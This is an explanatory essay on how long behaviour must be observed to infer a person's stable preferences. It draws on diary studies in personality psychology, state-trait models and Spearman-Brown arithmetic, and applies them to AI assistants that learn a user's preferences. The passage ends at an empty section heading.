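# How Long Must Behavior Be Observed to Reveal Stable Preferences?

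## What does it mean to infer a stable preference from a window of behavior?

Preference inference means working out from a person's behavior how they rank their options. Economists do it with purchases, psychologists with diaries and repeated questionnaires, and engineers with clicks, ratings and conversations. In all these fields, inference is difficult because people act differently from one hour to the next, and some of what they want changes over the years. An observer who has seen only a stretch of someone's behavior must judge how much of it reflects stable preferences rather than the circumstances of the day, and how long those preferences will last.

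If a user asks an AI assistant for short, blunt answers on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday evening, she may simply prefer such answers, or she may be tired after work. Her questions may all have been quick ones about a spreadsheet, where almost anyone would want a short reply. She may also have no leaning either way and have asked for brevity three times by chance.

Designers of such assistants have not settled how to tell these apart. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the same problem with a user exploring a new hobby and an expert with a consistent working style, and adds that current methods treat personalization as a static task. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) separates three timescales: the immediate context should guide a single reply, patterns within a session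 reveal temporary goals, and long-term learning captures what is stable about the user. This division is sensible, but it requires a way to decide which timescale a given request belongs to.

### Trait, state, noise and drift

Suppose an observer could score each evening from 0 to 10 for how much brevity the user asks for. The score on evening t is then a sum of three parts:

Y(t) = T + S(t) + e(t)

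T is the trait, the part of her behavior that stays the same across occasions. Here it reflects her lasting preference for brevity. S(t) is the state, a real but passing condition such as fatigue or the demands of the task. e(t) is noise from slips, careless wording and scoring errors. *Using Multigroup-Multiphase Latent State-Trait Models to Study Treatment-Induced Changes* (Geiser, Griffin and Shiffman, 2016) used a sum of this form, from latent state-trait theory, to describe the moods of people giving up smoking. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) applies the same division to the messages people send to language models, where a user who writes of hours spent stuck and rising panic is showing a state.

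State and noise are easy to confuse because both move one evening's score away from T, but they behave differently when the measurement is soon repeated. If the user asks a similar question ten minutes later, she is still tired and her fatigue still shifts the score toward brevity, while the noise takes a new random value. Her fatigue gives the assistant good reason to keep tonight's answers short, but a slip of wording shouldn't affect its answers.

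Suppose her three scores are 8, 9 and 8. The observer has three equations and seven unknowns: one trait, three states and three noise terms. A trait of 8 with a little noise fits the scores exactly, and so does a trait of 5 with fatigue adding about 3 points each evening. More observations on similar weekday evenings would average out the noise, but they would not distinguish these two explanations if she is equally tired each time. Observing her on a Saturday when she is rested would help, as would a weekday evening with a task that rewards a long answer.

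So far T has been a constant. To let the preference itself change, give the trait a date:

T(t) = T(t−1) + d(t)

The term d(t) is drift. It may be tiny each day and add up over months, or it may be zero for years and then large once, for example when she changes jobs. Drift lasts, because each day's trait starts from where the previous day's left off, whereas a state fades. *Longitudinal relations between child emotional difficulties and parent-child closeness* describes a related model from psychology called STARTS (Stable Trait, Autoregressive Trait and State). It splits each score into a part that never changes, a part that changes slowly because each value depends on the one before, and a part specific to the occasion.

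The explanations make different predictions:

| Source of the three requests | Thursday evening | The same week next year |
|---|---|---|
| Trait, no drift | Short answers again, tired or not | Short answers again |
| State: fatigue | Short if she is tired, longer if she had the day off | Depends on how tired she is then |
| State: kind of task | Short for another quick lookup, longer for a hard explanation | Depends on what she is working on |
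| Noise | Even odds | Even odds |
| Trait with drift | Short, since one day leaves little room for gradual drift | Uncertain, and more so the faster the drift |

In the Thursday column, four of the five rows predict a short answer if Thursday is another tiring day with another spreadsheet. An assistant that correctly guesses "short" therefore learns almost nothing about which row is true. The rows' predictions differ more for next year or for an unusual Thursday.

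### Three spans of time

"How long?" can mean at least three things here.

The observation window is the stretch of behavior from which the observer infers the preference, in this case Monday to Wednesday. The period of validity is how long the inferred preference remains true of the person. A conclusion drawn from three evenings might by luck hold for ten years, and she might start a new job next week that changes a preference observed for ten years. Lengthening the window usually makes an estimate of her past preference more precise, but she can still change afterward.

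*HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether language models keep up with users whose preferences evolve. It lays conversations out on a six-month calendar and records the day on which the user last expressed each preference. The number of days since then is the preference's staleness, and by default a preference more than 30 days stale becomes eligible for a recall question. Staleness measures the age of the evidence, so it is at best a rough guide to how long the preference stays valid. A preference may change the day after the user expresses it or still hold 150 days later.

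A person's planning horizon is how far ahead she looks when she chooses, which is separate from how long an observer watches her. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect reward, expresses this horizon with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its full worth, so a small γ means a short horizon. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) mentions health apps whose users set goals for under a year, one to two years, or longer maintenance. Someone who watches such a user for one afternoon sees only a few hours of behavior, though the user may be planning years ahead.

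Assuming the wrong horizon distorts the inferred preference. Suppose a short answer is worth 1 to the user tonight, and a long explanation is worth nothing tonight but 3 ten evenings later, when she can do the task without help. With γ = 0.9, the explanation is worth 3 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.05, tonight, so she should ask for it. With γ = 0.8, it is worth about 0.32, so she should ask for the short answer. If her true γ is 0.8 but the observer assumes 0.9, the observer will see her choose the short answer and wrongly conclude that she values later understanding at less than 2.9. She values it at 3 but discounts the future more than the observer assumes. Yao and colleagues point out that researchers usually fix the discount factor in advance from what they know of the field, and that a wrong choice can lead them to infer a reward that reproduces the person's behavior but differs from her actual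 reward.

### Measures of stability

Most of the evidence on stability comes from psychologists who measure many people and compare them with one another. Four measures recur in this work, and a hypothetical example helps show how they relate. Researchers score each user in a large group for brevity on one evening. The scores have a variance of 10, of which 4 comes from differences in trait, 3 from differences in state and 3 from noise.

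Geiser and colleagues define reliability as the share of variance in a measure that reflects real differences between people rather than error. Temporary states such as fatigue are real differences, so their variance counts along with that of stable traits, and the reliability of a single evening's score is (4 + 3)/10 = 0.7. A measure can therefore be highly reliable and still provide little information about anyone's lasting preferences, because it may be accurately measuring that evening's mood.

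The test-retest correlation is the correlation between the same people's scores on the same measure at two times. If the measurements are ten minutes apart, people carry the same state into both, and the correlation is 0.7. Geiser and colleagues give mood as an example of a state that carries over, because a departure from one's usual mood typically lasts at least a few hours. After a month, people are in new states and only the trait is shared, so the correlation falls to 4/10 = 0.4. If traits drift by different amounts in different people, the correlation over a year will usually be lower still.

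The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of total variance in repeated measurements that lies between persons. With scores from many well-separated evenings, trait differences produce a variance of 4 between persons, and the remaining variance of 6 lies within persons, so the ICC is 4/10, or 0.4.

Cross-situational consistency is the degree to which people keep their order relative to one another when the situation changes. If the order of four users by preference for brevity is Ana, Ben, Cem, Dora in spreadsheet work and Ben, Ana, Cem, Dora in travel planning, the rank correlation is 0.8. *Stick to your role!*, a study of the values that language models express, illustrates this with the question "Does Jack always value Tradition more than Jane does?" It also considers whether Jack always values tradition more than benevolence. This second question is about the order of one person's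 values, which is closer to what an assistant needs to know. Our evening user's rank among other users matters less to her than whether she prefers short or thorough answers.

Correlations between people don't show a change that everyone shares equally. Suppose four users score 2, 4, 6 and 8 this year and 4, 6, 8 and 10 next year. The correlation is a perfect 1.0, but every score has risen by two points, and an assistant that stored this year's scores would be wrong about all four users. Psychologists therefore report both rank-order stability, which *Changing or stable* defines as the test-retest correlation, and mean-level change, which is the shift in the group's average. *Key insights from studies on the stability of personality disorders* makes the same distinction for symptoms, since patients may keep their order while the group's average rises or falls.

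The consistency version of the ICC ignores a shift shared by all users, so it gives 1.0 for the four users above. The absolute-agreement version counts that shift as disagreement and gives about 0.77. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, since a higher consistency value is a sign of systematic bias between the measurements. Anyone who quotes "an ICC of 0.8" as evidence that preferences last should say which version it is.

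### How machines infer a preference

Engineers usually start from choices. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a number, its reward r, and makes the chance of choosing A over B a logistic function of the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The choice probabilities depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change them. If a short answer has a reward of 1.2 for the user and a long one 0.2, the difference is 1 and she picks the short answer with probability 0.73. She then picks three short answers in a row with probability of about 0.39, compared with 0.125 for an indifferent user. Her three evenings therefore favor a mild preference over no preference by roughly three to one, which is weak evidence.

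That calculation assumes that her choices are independent and come from one fixed difference in reward. The model includes a trait and noise but no state. A second user normally favors long answers by 1, but fatigue shifts her preference by 2 toward short ones, so on a tired evening she also picks the short answer with probability 0.73. A Bradley-Terry model fitted only to tired evenings would assign both women the same difference in reward.

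Training on human comparisons builds on this formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game. The person picked the better clip, called them equal, or declined to compare them. One neural network learned a reward that made the recorded choices probable, and a second learned to act to collect that reward as new comparisons came in. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the better option is obvious. This assumption lowers the 0.73 above to 0.71 and caps the probability at 0.95, however strong the preference.

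Engineers use much the same method for language models, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They adapt a language model to give each answer a single score, train it to score the answers people chose above the ones they rejected, and then tune the assistant to produce answers that score highly.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers preferences from actions instead of verdicts. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, describe it as learning the reward function that best explains the behavior of an optimal or nearly optimal agent. An IRL system would look at the user's whole session, including her follow-up questions and the point at which she stopped reading, and search for rewards that would make that sequence nearly optimal. The usual model of "nearly optimal" makes the probability of an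 action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total discounted reward she can expect after taking it. At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows she almost always takes the best action. Q depends on her planning horizon through the discount factor, so a wrong discount factor distorts the inferred rewards.

Each method in its usual form assumes that the reward does not change. The comparison method of Christiano and colleagues updates its estimate as data arrive, but it fits a single reward function to all the comparisons gathered so far. Standard IRL assumes a stationary demonstrator, one whose policy (her rule for choosing actions) does not change. That assumption can fail even when the reward is constant. Giles and Chan give the example of a listener who does not know how much she enjoys a genre of music until she has tried it. Lambert traces the assumption of a fixed reward to the origins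 of reinforcement learning in control problems, where a given action in a given situation earns a fixed return, and objects that human preferences drift constantly. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider static preferences a reasonable assumption when a system deals with a person over a fairly short time, but a false one in general.

Assuming that a preference is stable can hide strong preferences that change over time. Suppose the evening user picks the short answer on 90 of 100 evenings this year and on 10 of 100 next year. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all 200 evenings would estimate a reward difference of zero, because she chose each kind of answer 100 times. That estimate implies she is indifferent, although she had a strong preference in each year.

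## How much does one occasion reveal, and what do more occasions add?

Three evenings are weak evidence about one user's taste for brevity. Psychologists have spent about a century measuring how weak such evidence is for other kinds of behavior. They correlate what people do on one occasion with what the same people do on another. The size of that correlation largely determines how many occasions an observer needs, and psychologists disagreed for decades about what a small correlation meant.

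### Single acts

Hartshorne and May (1928) gave schoolchildren chances to lie, cheat and steal in different settings. A child who cheated in one setting was only somewhat more likely than other children to cheat in another. Walter Mischel reviewed this work and several similar studies in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) puts the correlations in that review at no more than about .3 to .4. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .3 means that someone who is above average in one situation has about a 60% chance of being above average in the other, compared with 50% by chance. In Fleeson's example, the most talkative people at a party are unlikely to be the most talkative in a seminar.

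Mischel took the low correlations to mean that traits have little influence compared with situations. According to *Consistency Within and Across Situations*, a chapter on the history of psychological measurement, he wanted psychologists to measure behavior in specific situations and stop treating it as a sign of underlying general traits.

Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that psychologists had been averaging behavior over too few days. A student's total score on 30 test questions is likely to predict later results better than the score on any one question, and Epstein argued that the same is true of days. When he averaged people's behavior, their self-reports and other people's ratings of them over many days, the correlations rose above .30, which had seemed to be the upper limit.

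### Six weeks of random moments

Mischel's evidence was mostly about single acts and Epstein's was about averages, so both could be right. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, estimated both kinds of correlation from the same records.

Diener and Larsen studied 42 students at the University of Illinois, half of them women. For six weeks, each student wore a watch with an alarm that went off at two random times a day. When it sounded, students filled in 41 scales about that moment, covering moods such as "happy" and "frustrated", physical activity, sociability and satisfaction with life. They also noted whether they were working or relaxing, alone or in conversation, and in a typical or a novel situation. Students taking an exam could wait up to an hour. Everyone handed in the forms daily, which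 kept them from filling in several days from memory. Diener and Larsen collected 3,512 reports, about 84 per student.

For physical activity, students' averages over the first three weeks correlated .58 with their averages over the next three. Unreliable measurement accounts for some of the gap between this correlation and 1. Correlating averages over odd days with averages over even days gave a reliability of .88, and dividing .58 by .88 gives a corrected correlation of .66. Working backward gives an expected correlation of .08 between two single occasions. A student's activity over three weeks therefore predicted the next three weeks fairly well, while activity on one occasion barely predicted activity on another.

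Life satisfaction had a corrected correlation of .99 between the two halves, and an estimated .87 even between single occasions. The figures for feeling sociable were only .35 and .03. Diener and Larsen suggest that some judgments remain stable once a person has formed them. That seems right for life satisfaction, which a student can report without thinking much about the last hour, whereas how much he walks can change with a new timetable.

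More recent diary work finds similar unevenness within a single family of traits. In *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being*, 199 people rated their own character strengths each day. Honesty and kindness varied less within each person than the average strength did. Teamwork varied more, as did leadership, which few people get the chance to show every day.

A student who never marks anything above 3 on a self-report will look stable whatever he feels. Diener and Larsen measured how each student used the rating scale and how much each wanted to look good. Adjusting for both lowered the three-week correlation for positive affect (feelings such as happiness and joy) only from .79 to .76.

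They also compared averages between situations, and sometimes found almost no relationship. Students' average sociability was reliable both at work and during recreation, with odd-even correlations of .82 and .80, but the correlation between the two averages was .01. Someone who observed these students only at work could have learned a good deal about how sociable they felt there, but almost nothing about how sociable they felt in their free time. The stable part may therefore be a pattern across situations rather than one overall level. For life satisfaction, however, the correlations between situations were all above .9.

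Some students were also more consistent than others. Those whose averages changed most between one pair of situations tended to change more between the other pairs too. The correlations between these changes ranged from .00 to .68 across the twelve responses. Changeable people may therefore need to be observed on more occasions than most.

### How averaging works

The arithmetic behind Epstein's reply uses the model in which each score is a trait plus a state plus noise. The state and the noise can be combined, since a tired evening misleads someone looking for the trait just as a slip does. Suppose the scores are scaled so that a single occasion has a variance of 1 across people, and the correlation between two occasions is r. Only the trait is common to both occasions, so the trait has variance r and everything else has variance 1 − r.

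Now average n occasions for each person. The trait is the same in every score, so its variance stays at r. The other departures are independent and partly cancel, so their variance falls to (1 − r)/n. The correlation between two such averages is the trait's share of their variance:

r_n = r / (r + (1 − r)/n) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. Solving it for n gives the number of occasions an observer needs to reach a chosen r_n:

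n = r_n(1 − r) / (r(1 − r_n))

For a target of .8, a common standard for a good measure, the number of occasions needed reduces to 4(1 − r)/r. The hypothetical brevity scores had a trait variance of 4 out of a total of 10, so r = .4 and six well-separated evenings are enough. At r = .25, 12 are needed.

Diener and Larsen used the formula in reverse to get from their three-week averages to single occasions. Their published figures fit it only if each three-week half contains 21 occasions, so an "occasion" here is a day with two reports. For a single moment the figure for physical activity would be nearer .04 than .08. With that unit, their data give the following:

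| Response | Corrected correlation of three-week averages | Estimate for single occasions (r) | Occasions for .8 | Occasions for .9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling sociable | .35 | .03 | 130 | 291 |
| Physical activity | .66 | .08 | 46 | 104 |
| Self-esteem | .84 | .20 | 16 | 36 |
| Positive affect | .95 | .48 | 5 | 10 |
| Life satisfaction | .99 | .87 | 1 | 2 |

For positive affect, four occasions fall just short, at .79. The top row is less certain than it looks, because at such low correlations a change of .01 in r changes the estimate by dozens of days.

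The benefit of adding occasions shrinks quickly. If the correlation is .25 with one occasion, it rises to .57 with four and .80 with twelve. Reaching .90 takes 27 occasions, and reaching .95 takes another 30.

r depends on how much the people in the group differ from one another, as well as on how much each of them fluctuates. Suppose the brevity scores came from a more uniform group, with a trait variance of 1 instead of 4 and the same variance of 6 within each person. Then r would be 1/7, or about .14, and reaching .8 would take 24 evenings instead of six. Yet six evenings would still measure each user with a standard error of one point on the ten-point scale, the same as in the first group. The extra evenings are needed only to rank people who are nearly alike, so a low r in a published study doesn't by itself mean that individuals are hard to measure. An assistant with one user has no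 ranking to do, so the standard error is the better guide for it.

### Weekly averages

Fleeson's own three studies, reported in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated Trait as Density Distributions* (2001), illustrate what averaging can do. Participants carried a handheld device for a few weeks and rated several times a day, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each of five traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, described what they were doing. The typical person regularly showed nearly every level of every trait. One person's ratings varied more from occasion to occasion than averages varied from person to person, and they varied as much as emotions do, which most people regard as fleeting. *How Stable, Really?* describes later work by Fleeson and Gallagher that also found more variation within persons than between them.

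But people's average behavior in one week correlates at about .9 with their average in another, which Fleeson calls one of the highest correlations in psychology. He proposes thinking of a trait as a person's whole distribution of behavior, which is wide for almost everyone but has a center that differs between people and changes little from week to week.

The formula explains why people whose behavior is very changeable should also have very stable averages, given enough reports. Suppose lasting differences between people account for only a fifth of the variance in single ratings, so r = .2. Someone who reports five times a day produces 35 ratings a week, and the formula then gives a correlation of .90 between weekly averages.

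That calculation uses an invented r. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* (Lindner, Aschwanden and colleagues, 2021) reports enough numbers for a check against real data. The study followed 136 people aged 60 to 91 for ten days. Twice a day, participants rated their experiences over the past two hours, such as feeling anxious or calm, and every evening they ticked which of 50 behaviors they had shown that day. The paper gives the intraclass correlation for each measure, which can stand in for r, and the correlation between averages from the two halves of the period. Each half contains about ten reports of experiences and five of behaviors. Putting the intraclass correlations into the Spearman-Brown formula gives the predictions below.

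| Trait | Experiences: predicted | Experiences: observed | Behaviors: predicted | Behaviors: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | .95 | .96 | .69 | .43 |
| Extraversion | .94 | .95 | .72 | .64 |
| Openness | .92 | .93 | .86 | .83 |
| Agreeableness (behaviors: disagreeableness) | .92 | .91 | .70 | .44 |
| Conscientiousness | .95 | .96 | .81 | .74 |

The formula is almost exactly right for experiences, but its predictions for behaviors are too optimistic in every case, and badly so for neurotic and disagreeable behavior. Lindner and colleagues warn that their two measures differ in more than subject matter, since the experience ratings use broad adjectives and the checklist asks about narrow, concrete acts. The formula's poorer performance for behaviors is a problem for anyone trying to infer preferences, because observers usually have data closer to the checklist.

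The failures probably occur because the derivation assumes that departures from the trait on different days are independent, which is false during a bad week. If someone quarrels with a neighbor on Monday and is still irritable on Thursday, those four days contain less information about them than four days scattered over a season.

Diener and Larsen's figures suggest how much this can matter. They compared odd days with even days, and the first half of the period with the second. Both comparisons set 21 days against another 21, so under the formula the two correlations should be about equal. They nearly are for positive affect (.83 for odd and even days, .79 for halves) and life satisfaction (.88 and .87). But for physical activity the correlation drops from .88 to .58, and for feeling sociable it drops from .96 to .34. These students seem to have kept to one level of sociability for some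 weeks and then moved to another, perhaps because of exams or new friends, or because their preferences drifted.

An observer collecting 46 daily reports of physical activity should therefore spread them out. Reports from a single six-week stretch could measure activity in those weeks very well but still predict the following term poorly. The estimate of 46 holds only if temporary conditions have time to average out and the trait does not change in the meantime.

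### A week against a year

In *The stability of intraindividual means and standard deviations of affect*, Shryock, Condon and Weston looked at a longer gap. They used two studies in which people reported their emotions many times during a short burst and again in later bursts, and tested how the number of reports per person affected the results. With about 14 reports per person, average emotion in one burst correlated at .50 with average emotion a year later. At that correlation, someone above average one year would have about a two-in-three chance of being above average the next.

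Fourteen reports is not many, since someone who answers five times a day produces them in three days. But .50 is well below Fleeson's .9, and it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from having fewer reports and how much from people changing over the year. Diener and Larsen's data allow a rough guess, because they imply a correlation of about .3 between single moments of positive affect. If that held here, averages of 14 reports would correlate at .86 between neighboring weeks, so most of the gap at one year would come from people changing. This is only suggestive, because the two studies measured emotion differently, but it fits with *Day-To-Day Affect is Surprisingly Stable*, which found that between a third and a half of the variance in daily affect was trait-like in a representative sample of Germans who reported up to three times over two years.

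Shryock and colleagues also asked how long it takes to learn how much a person varies, rather than her average. Over a year, standard deviations needed about 42 reports to reach .50, three times as many as averages, and for many emotions they never reached it with the data available. Fleeson had found that variability was a stable characteristic of persons, but over two to three weeks. In Lindner and colleagues' data, the variability of experiences correlated at .54 to .82 between the two halves, and that of behaviors at only .24 to .34. So an observer may learn fairly soon that a user usually asks for short answers, but still know little about how consistently she does so.

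Some published rules for the number of reports are more lenient than they seem. *Assessing repetitive negative thinking in daily life* found that with eight prompts a day, averages over eight days correlated above .95 with averages over the full record, which ran to 14 days. But the full record's 112 prompts include the 64 from those eight days, so the two averages would correlate at √(64/112), or about .76, even if people did not differ and every answer were random noise. A fair test would compare averages from separate periods. *Measuring affect dynamics* (Pirla, Taquet and Quoidbach, 2022) recommends collecting 20 observations from each of 200 participants, but this recommendation concerns how large a study must be to have adequate statistical power, which is a different question.

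A questionnaire that asks people what they are generally like takes only minutes, because each person does the averaging in her head. But the results agree only partly with averages of daily reports, so the two are evidently not interchangeable. In Lindner and colleagues' study, questionnaire scores correlated at .41 to .57 with average daily experiences for four of the five traits, and the correlation for openness was slightly negative. *Trait agreeableness moderates the relationship between induced state agreeableness and feeling states*, a study of 74 people, reports correlations of .44 for conscientiousness and .18 for agreeableness. Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in wording, and a person may also know things about herself that ten days of reports miss.

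### Predicting the next act

Mischel and Philip Peake accepted in 1982 that Epstein's averages were stable. But they objected that averaging over situations treats the differences between situations as error and cancels them out, when those differences are a large part of what a psychologist should explain. Someone who is warm with friends and cold with strangers gets a middling average that doesn't describe how she behaves with either group.

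Psychologists who favored averaging conceded part of this. Epstein warned in another paper that inappropriate averaging loses information and can make a measure less reliable and less valid. Diener and Larsen note that correlations almost inevitably grow as researchers average over more occasions, so a high correlation may reflect the number of occasions more than the strength of the trait. They also say that their high correlations don't make personality any better at explaining a single response.

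Fleeson answers that the two camps were predicting different things. Traits predict a person's average behavior over weeks very well, but her behavior at a given moment badly. By the same algebra, the correlation between the average of n past occasions and one new occasion is √(r × r_n). As n grows, r_n approaches 1, so the correlation rises toward a limit of √r. For physical activity, with r = .08, 46 days of observation give a correlation of .25 and an endless record would give .28, no better than the correlations that discouraged Mischel. The limit is .69 for positive affect and .93 for life satisfaction.

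An assistant needs the evening user's average to choose a default length for her answers, and more evenings keep improving that estimate. It also has to predict what length she will want tonight, and past evenings help with that only up to a limit. With r = .4, the average of twelve evenings correlates .60 with tonight's score, and more evenings can't raise the correlation above .63. Lasting preferences account for 40% of the variance in single-evening scores. States account for another 30%, which an average of past evenings doesn't capture. If she mentions that she is in a hurry, that may well improve tonight's answer more than another year of logs would.

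## Is the stable part an average or a pattern across situations?

The evening user's hurry is temporary, but the way she responds to it may last for years. Walter Mischel came to think that such patterns are a large part of what stays the same in a person. Psychologists call them if-then patterns. For example, a child might become aggressive when teased but stay calm when praised.

An average can hide such a pattern completely. Suppose two users, Eva and Finn, have these long-run scores for brevity, on the same scale from 0 to 10, in three kinds of task:

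| Task | Eva | Finn |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet work | 8 | 2 |
| Travel planning | 5 | 5 |
| Health questions | 2 | 8 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

If the two users do each task equally often, their preferred answer lengths have the same average and spread. But an assistant that gave both of them medium-length answers would suit them only when they were planning a trip.

### Six weeks at a summer camp

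In 1929 Theodore Newcomb published a study of 51 boys at a summer camp, in which he looked for consistent introverts and extraverts across 21 situations. The average correlation between situations was about .14. In 1994 Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright published a study of children at a summer camp for those with behavior problems, in which they looked for a pattern in the inconsistency.

Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, describe the study. Observers followed children aged 7 to 13 for six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child. Earlier researchers had sorted behavior by place or activity, but a child can meet both teasing and kindness in the same dining hall. So the team first asked children and staff to describe particular children, and noted the conditions they attached, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Most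 of these conditions concerned whether an encounter was pleasant and whether it was with an adult or another child. The team settled on five situations:

- another child teased, provoked or threatened the child
- an adult warned the child
- an adult gave the child a time-out
- another child made a friendly approach
- an adult praised the child

Nearly everyone is more aggressive when teased than when praised, so the researchers scored each child relative to the other children in the same situation. They split each child's record in half and correlated the five scores from one half with the five from the other. This correlation measures only the shape of a child's pattern, not the child's overall level. If departures from a child's average were just noise, the correlations would average zero.

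The correlations between the two halves of each child's data averaged .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for friendly, helpful talk. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult warned him, but less so than average when another child approached him kindly. A second child was most aggressive, relative to the others, when someone approached him kindly. The two halves correlated at .89 for the first child and .49 for the second, but a correlation over five points is so noisy that neither figure means much alone, and the averages across children are the better evidence.

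The researchers also looked at the three unpleasant situations alone. Verbal aggression (.48) and compliance (.45) were about as stable as before, while the stability of whining fell to .08. An observer who grouped all three situations as "someone treats the child badly" might have missed a stable difference between a child who becomes verbally aggressive when teased and one who does so when warned.

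Moskowitz and Zuroff point to a limit of this design in *Flux, Pulse, and Spin*. The two halves were a random split of the same six weeks, so the correlations measure how reliable a pattern was within one summer. We can't tell from them whether it would return the next summer, or even whether it held from the first three weeks to the last three. This matters because Diener and Larsen's students changed in sociability from the first half of their six weeks to the second.

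### How one person can produce a pattern

Mischel and Shoda's model explains how a person's behavior can change from one situation to the next while the underlying personality stays the same. It treats personality as a network of five types of mental units: ways of interpreting people and events, expectations and beliefs, feelings, goals and values, and skills and plans for acting.

When someone enters a situation, its features activate some units and inhibit others. The active units then influence one another through connections that differ between people but stay largely the same within a person. Eventually this activity reaches the plans for acting, and the person acts. That action may change the situation, which starts the process again.

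In Mischel and Shoda's example, someone waiting for medical test results notices a worrying sign and interprets it as a threat to her health. She becomes anxious, looks for more signs, and finds the threat more convincing. She also comes to believe she can't control the outcome, which makes her more anxious, and she falls back on defensive habits. A person with a weaker connection between "threat" and "I can't control this" might start with the same worry but phone the doctor instead.

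Mischel and Shoda simulated 100 people with different connections and exposed them to 15 situations. The simulated people's patterns had an average stability of .66, but this number depends on how much randomness the programmers put in, so it isn't evidence about humans. Some simulated people also showed more of the behavior on average than others, although the program contained no unit for a general disposition. A steady average can therefore be a by-product of a person's responses to particular situations. If a user's requests for brevity average 5 month after month, that doesn't show that she has a general preference for medium-length answers.

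### Keeping both

Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, distinguishes the height of a person's profile, which reflects the average, from its shape. Latent state-trait theory, the source of the trait-plus-state-plus-noise model used for the evening user, can represent both. *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* (2025) defines the latent state as a person's expected score in a given situation and the latent trait as that person's expected score when the situation is not specified. The state residual is the difference between the two, and measurement error is the difference between the observed score and the latent state.

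Reliability then has two components, which *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory* (2025) calls consistency and occasion-specificity. For the brevity scores, the reliability of .7 divides into a consistency of .4 and an occasion-specificity of .3.

If-then patterns end up in the second component. When researchers don't record the situation, as *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* (2025) explains, the state residual mixes what the situation does to everybody with each person's own response to it. Eva's three extra points for spreadsheet work would count as a passing state, even though they come back every time she opens a spreadsheet. If the observer records the kind of task, k, the score can be divided further:

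Y(t) = M(k) + T + P(k) + S(t) + e(t)

M(k) is the effect of task k on everyone, T is the person's average, and P(k) is the person's lasting departure from that average in task k. S(t) now covers only temporary conditions, such as fatigue. If M is zero, Eva's T is 5 and her P values for the three tasks are +3, 0 and −3.

This also raises the limit of .63 on how well past evenings can predict a single new one. If two thirds of the state variance really comes from lasting responses to kinds of task, an assistant using both the user's pattern and tonight's task could reach √.6, or about .77.

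Fleeson's work on distributions of behavior led to a second way of keeping both. *Whole trait theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2015) gives every trait a descriptive part, the person's distribution of behavior, and an explanatory part, the mental processes that produce it. The theory needs the explanatory part to distinguish Eva from Finn, who have identical distributions and differ only in the processes behind them.

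### Steady people or steady surroundings?

Someone who keeps the same job and friends faces much the same situations every week, so Fleeson's steady weekly averages might reflect people's routines more than their personalities.

Fleeson and Law (2015), in *Trait enactments as density distributions*, tested this by taking 97 people out of their usual surroundings and into a controlled laboratory for 20 one-hour sessions each, where 183 observers rated their behavior. The averages and other features of their distributions were still highly consistent, with correlations of about .80, which Fleeson and Law attribute to the people rather than the situations. The observers also saw more variation within each person than between people, so the wide swings in earlier diary studies weren't just in how participants saw their own behavior. The consistency is good evidence against the routine explanation,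 but weaker evidence about life elsewhere, because someone who is reliably talkative in a laboratory can be reliably quiet at home.

In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026) distinguish two meanings of "the situation". Contact is what a person encounters, and construal is how she interprets it. Two commuters in the same traffic jam have the same contact but different construals if one feels trapped while the other enjoys the music.

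In their everyday study, 1,596 adults reported on their current behavior and situation several times a day, in up to five waves about five months apart. The intraclass correlations (ICCs) for personality states, such as how sociable someone felt just then, were .48 to .58, so about half of the variance lay between people. For perceptions of the situation, such as whether work needed doing, they were only .11 to .25. If steady surroundings caused steady behavior, we would expect people to differ more consistently in the situations they reported. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the situation questionnaire was very short, and noisier measures give lower ICCs.

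Bauditz and colleagues also ran a laboratory study in which students met online each week in small groups of strangers and followed a set protocol. Contact was nearly the same for everyone, yet the links between how people saw a session and how they behaved were about as strong as in everyday life. The researchers conclude that these links depend mostly on construal. Contact still mattered in everyday life, sometimes enough to reverse a link. When people felt more duty than usual, they behaved more conscientiously than usual during work but less conscientiously than usual during relaxation. Pooling work and relaxation could hide both relationships.

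It is harder for an assistant to tell how a user construes a situation than to identify the situation itself. Its logs may record that two users both asked about a spreadsheet, but not that one finds spreadsheets tedious and the other is trying to learn.

### Length is not variety

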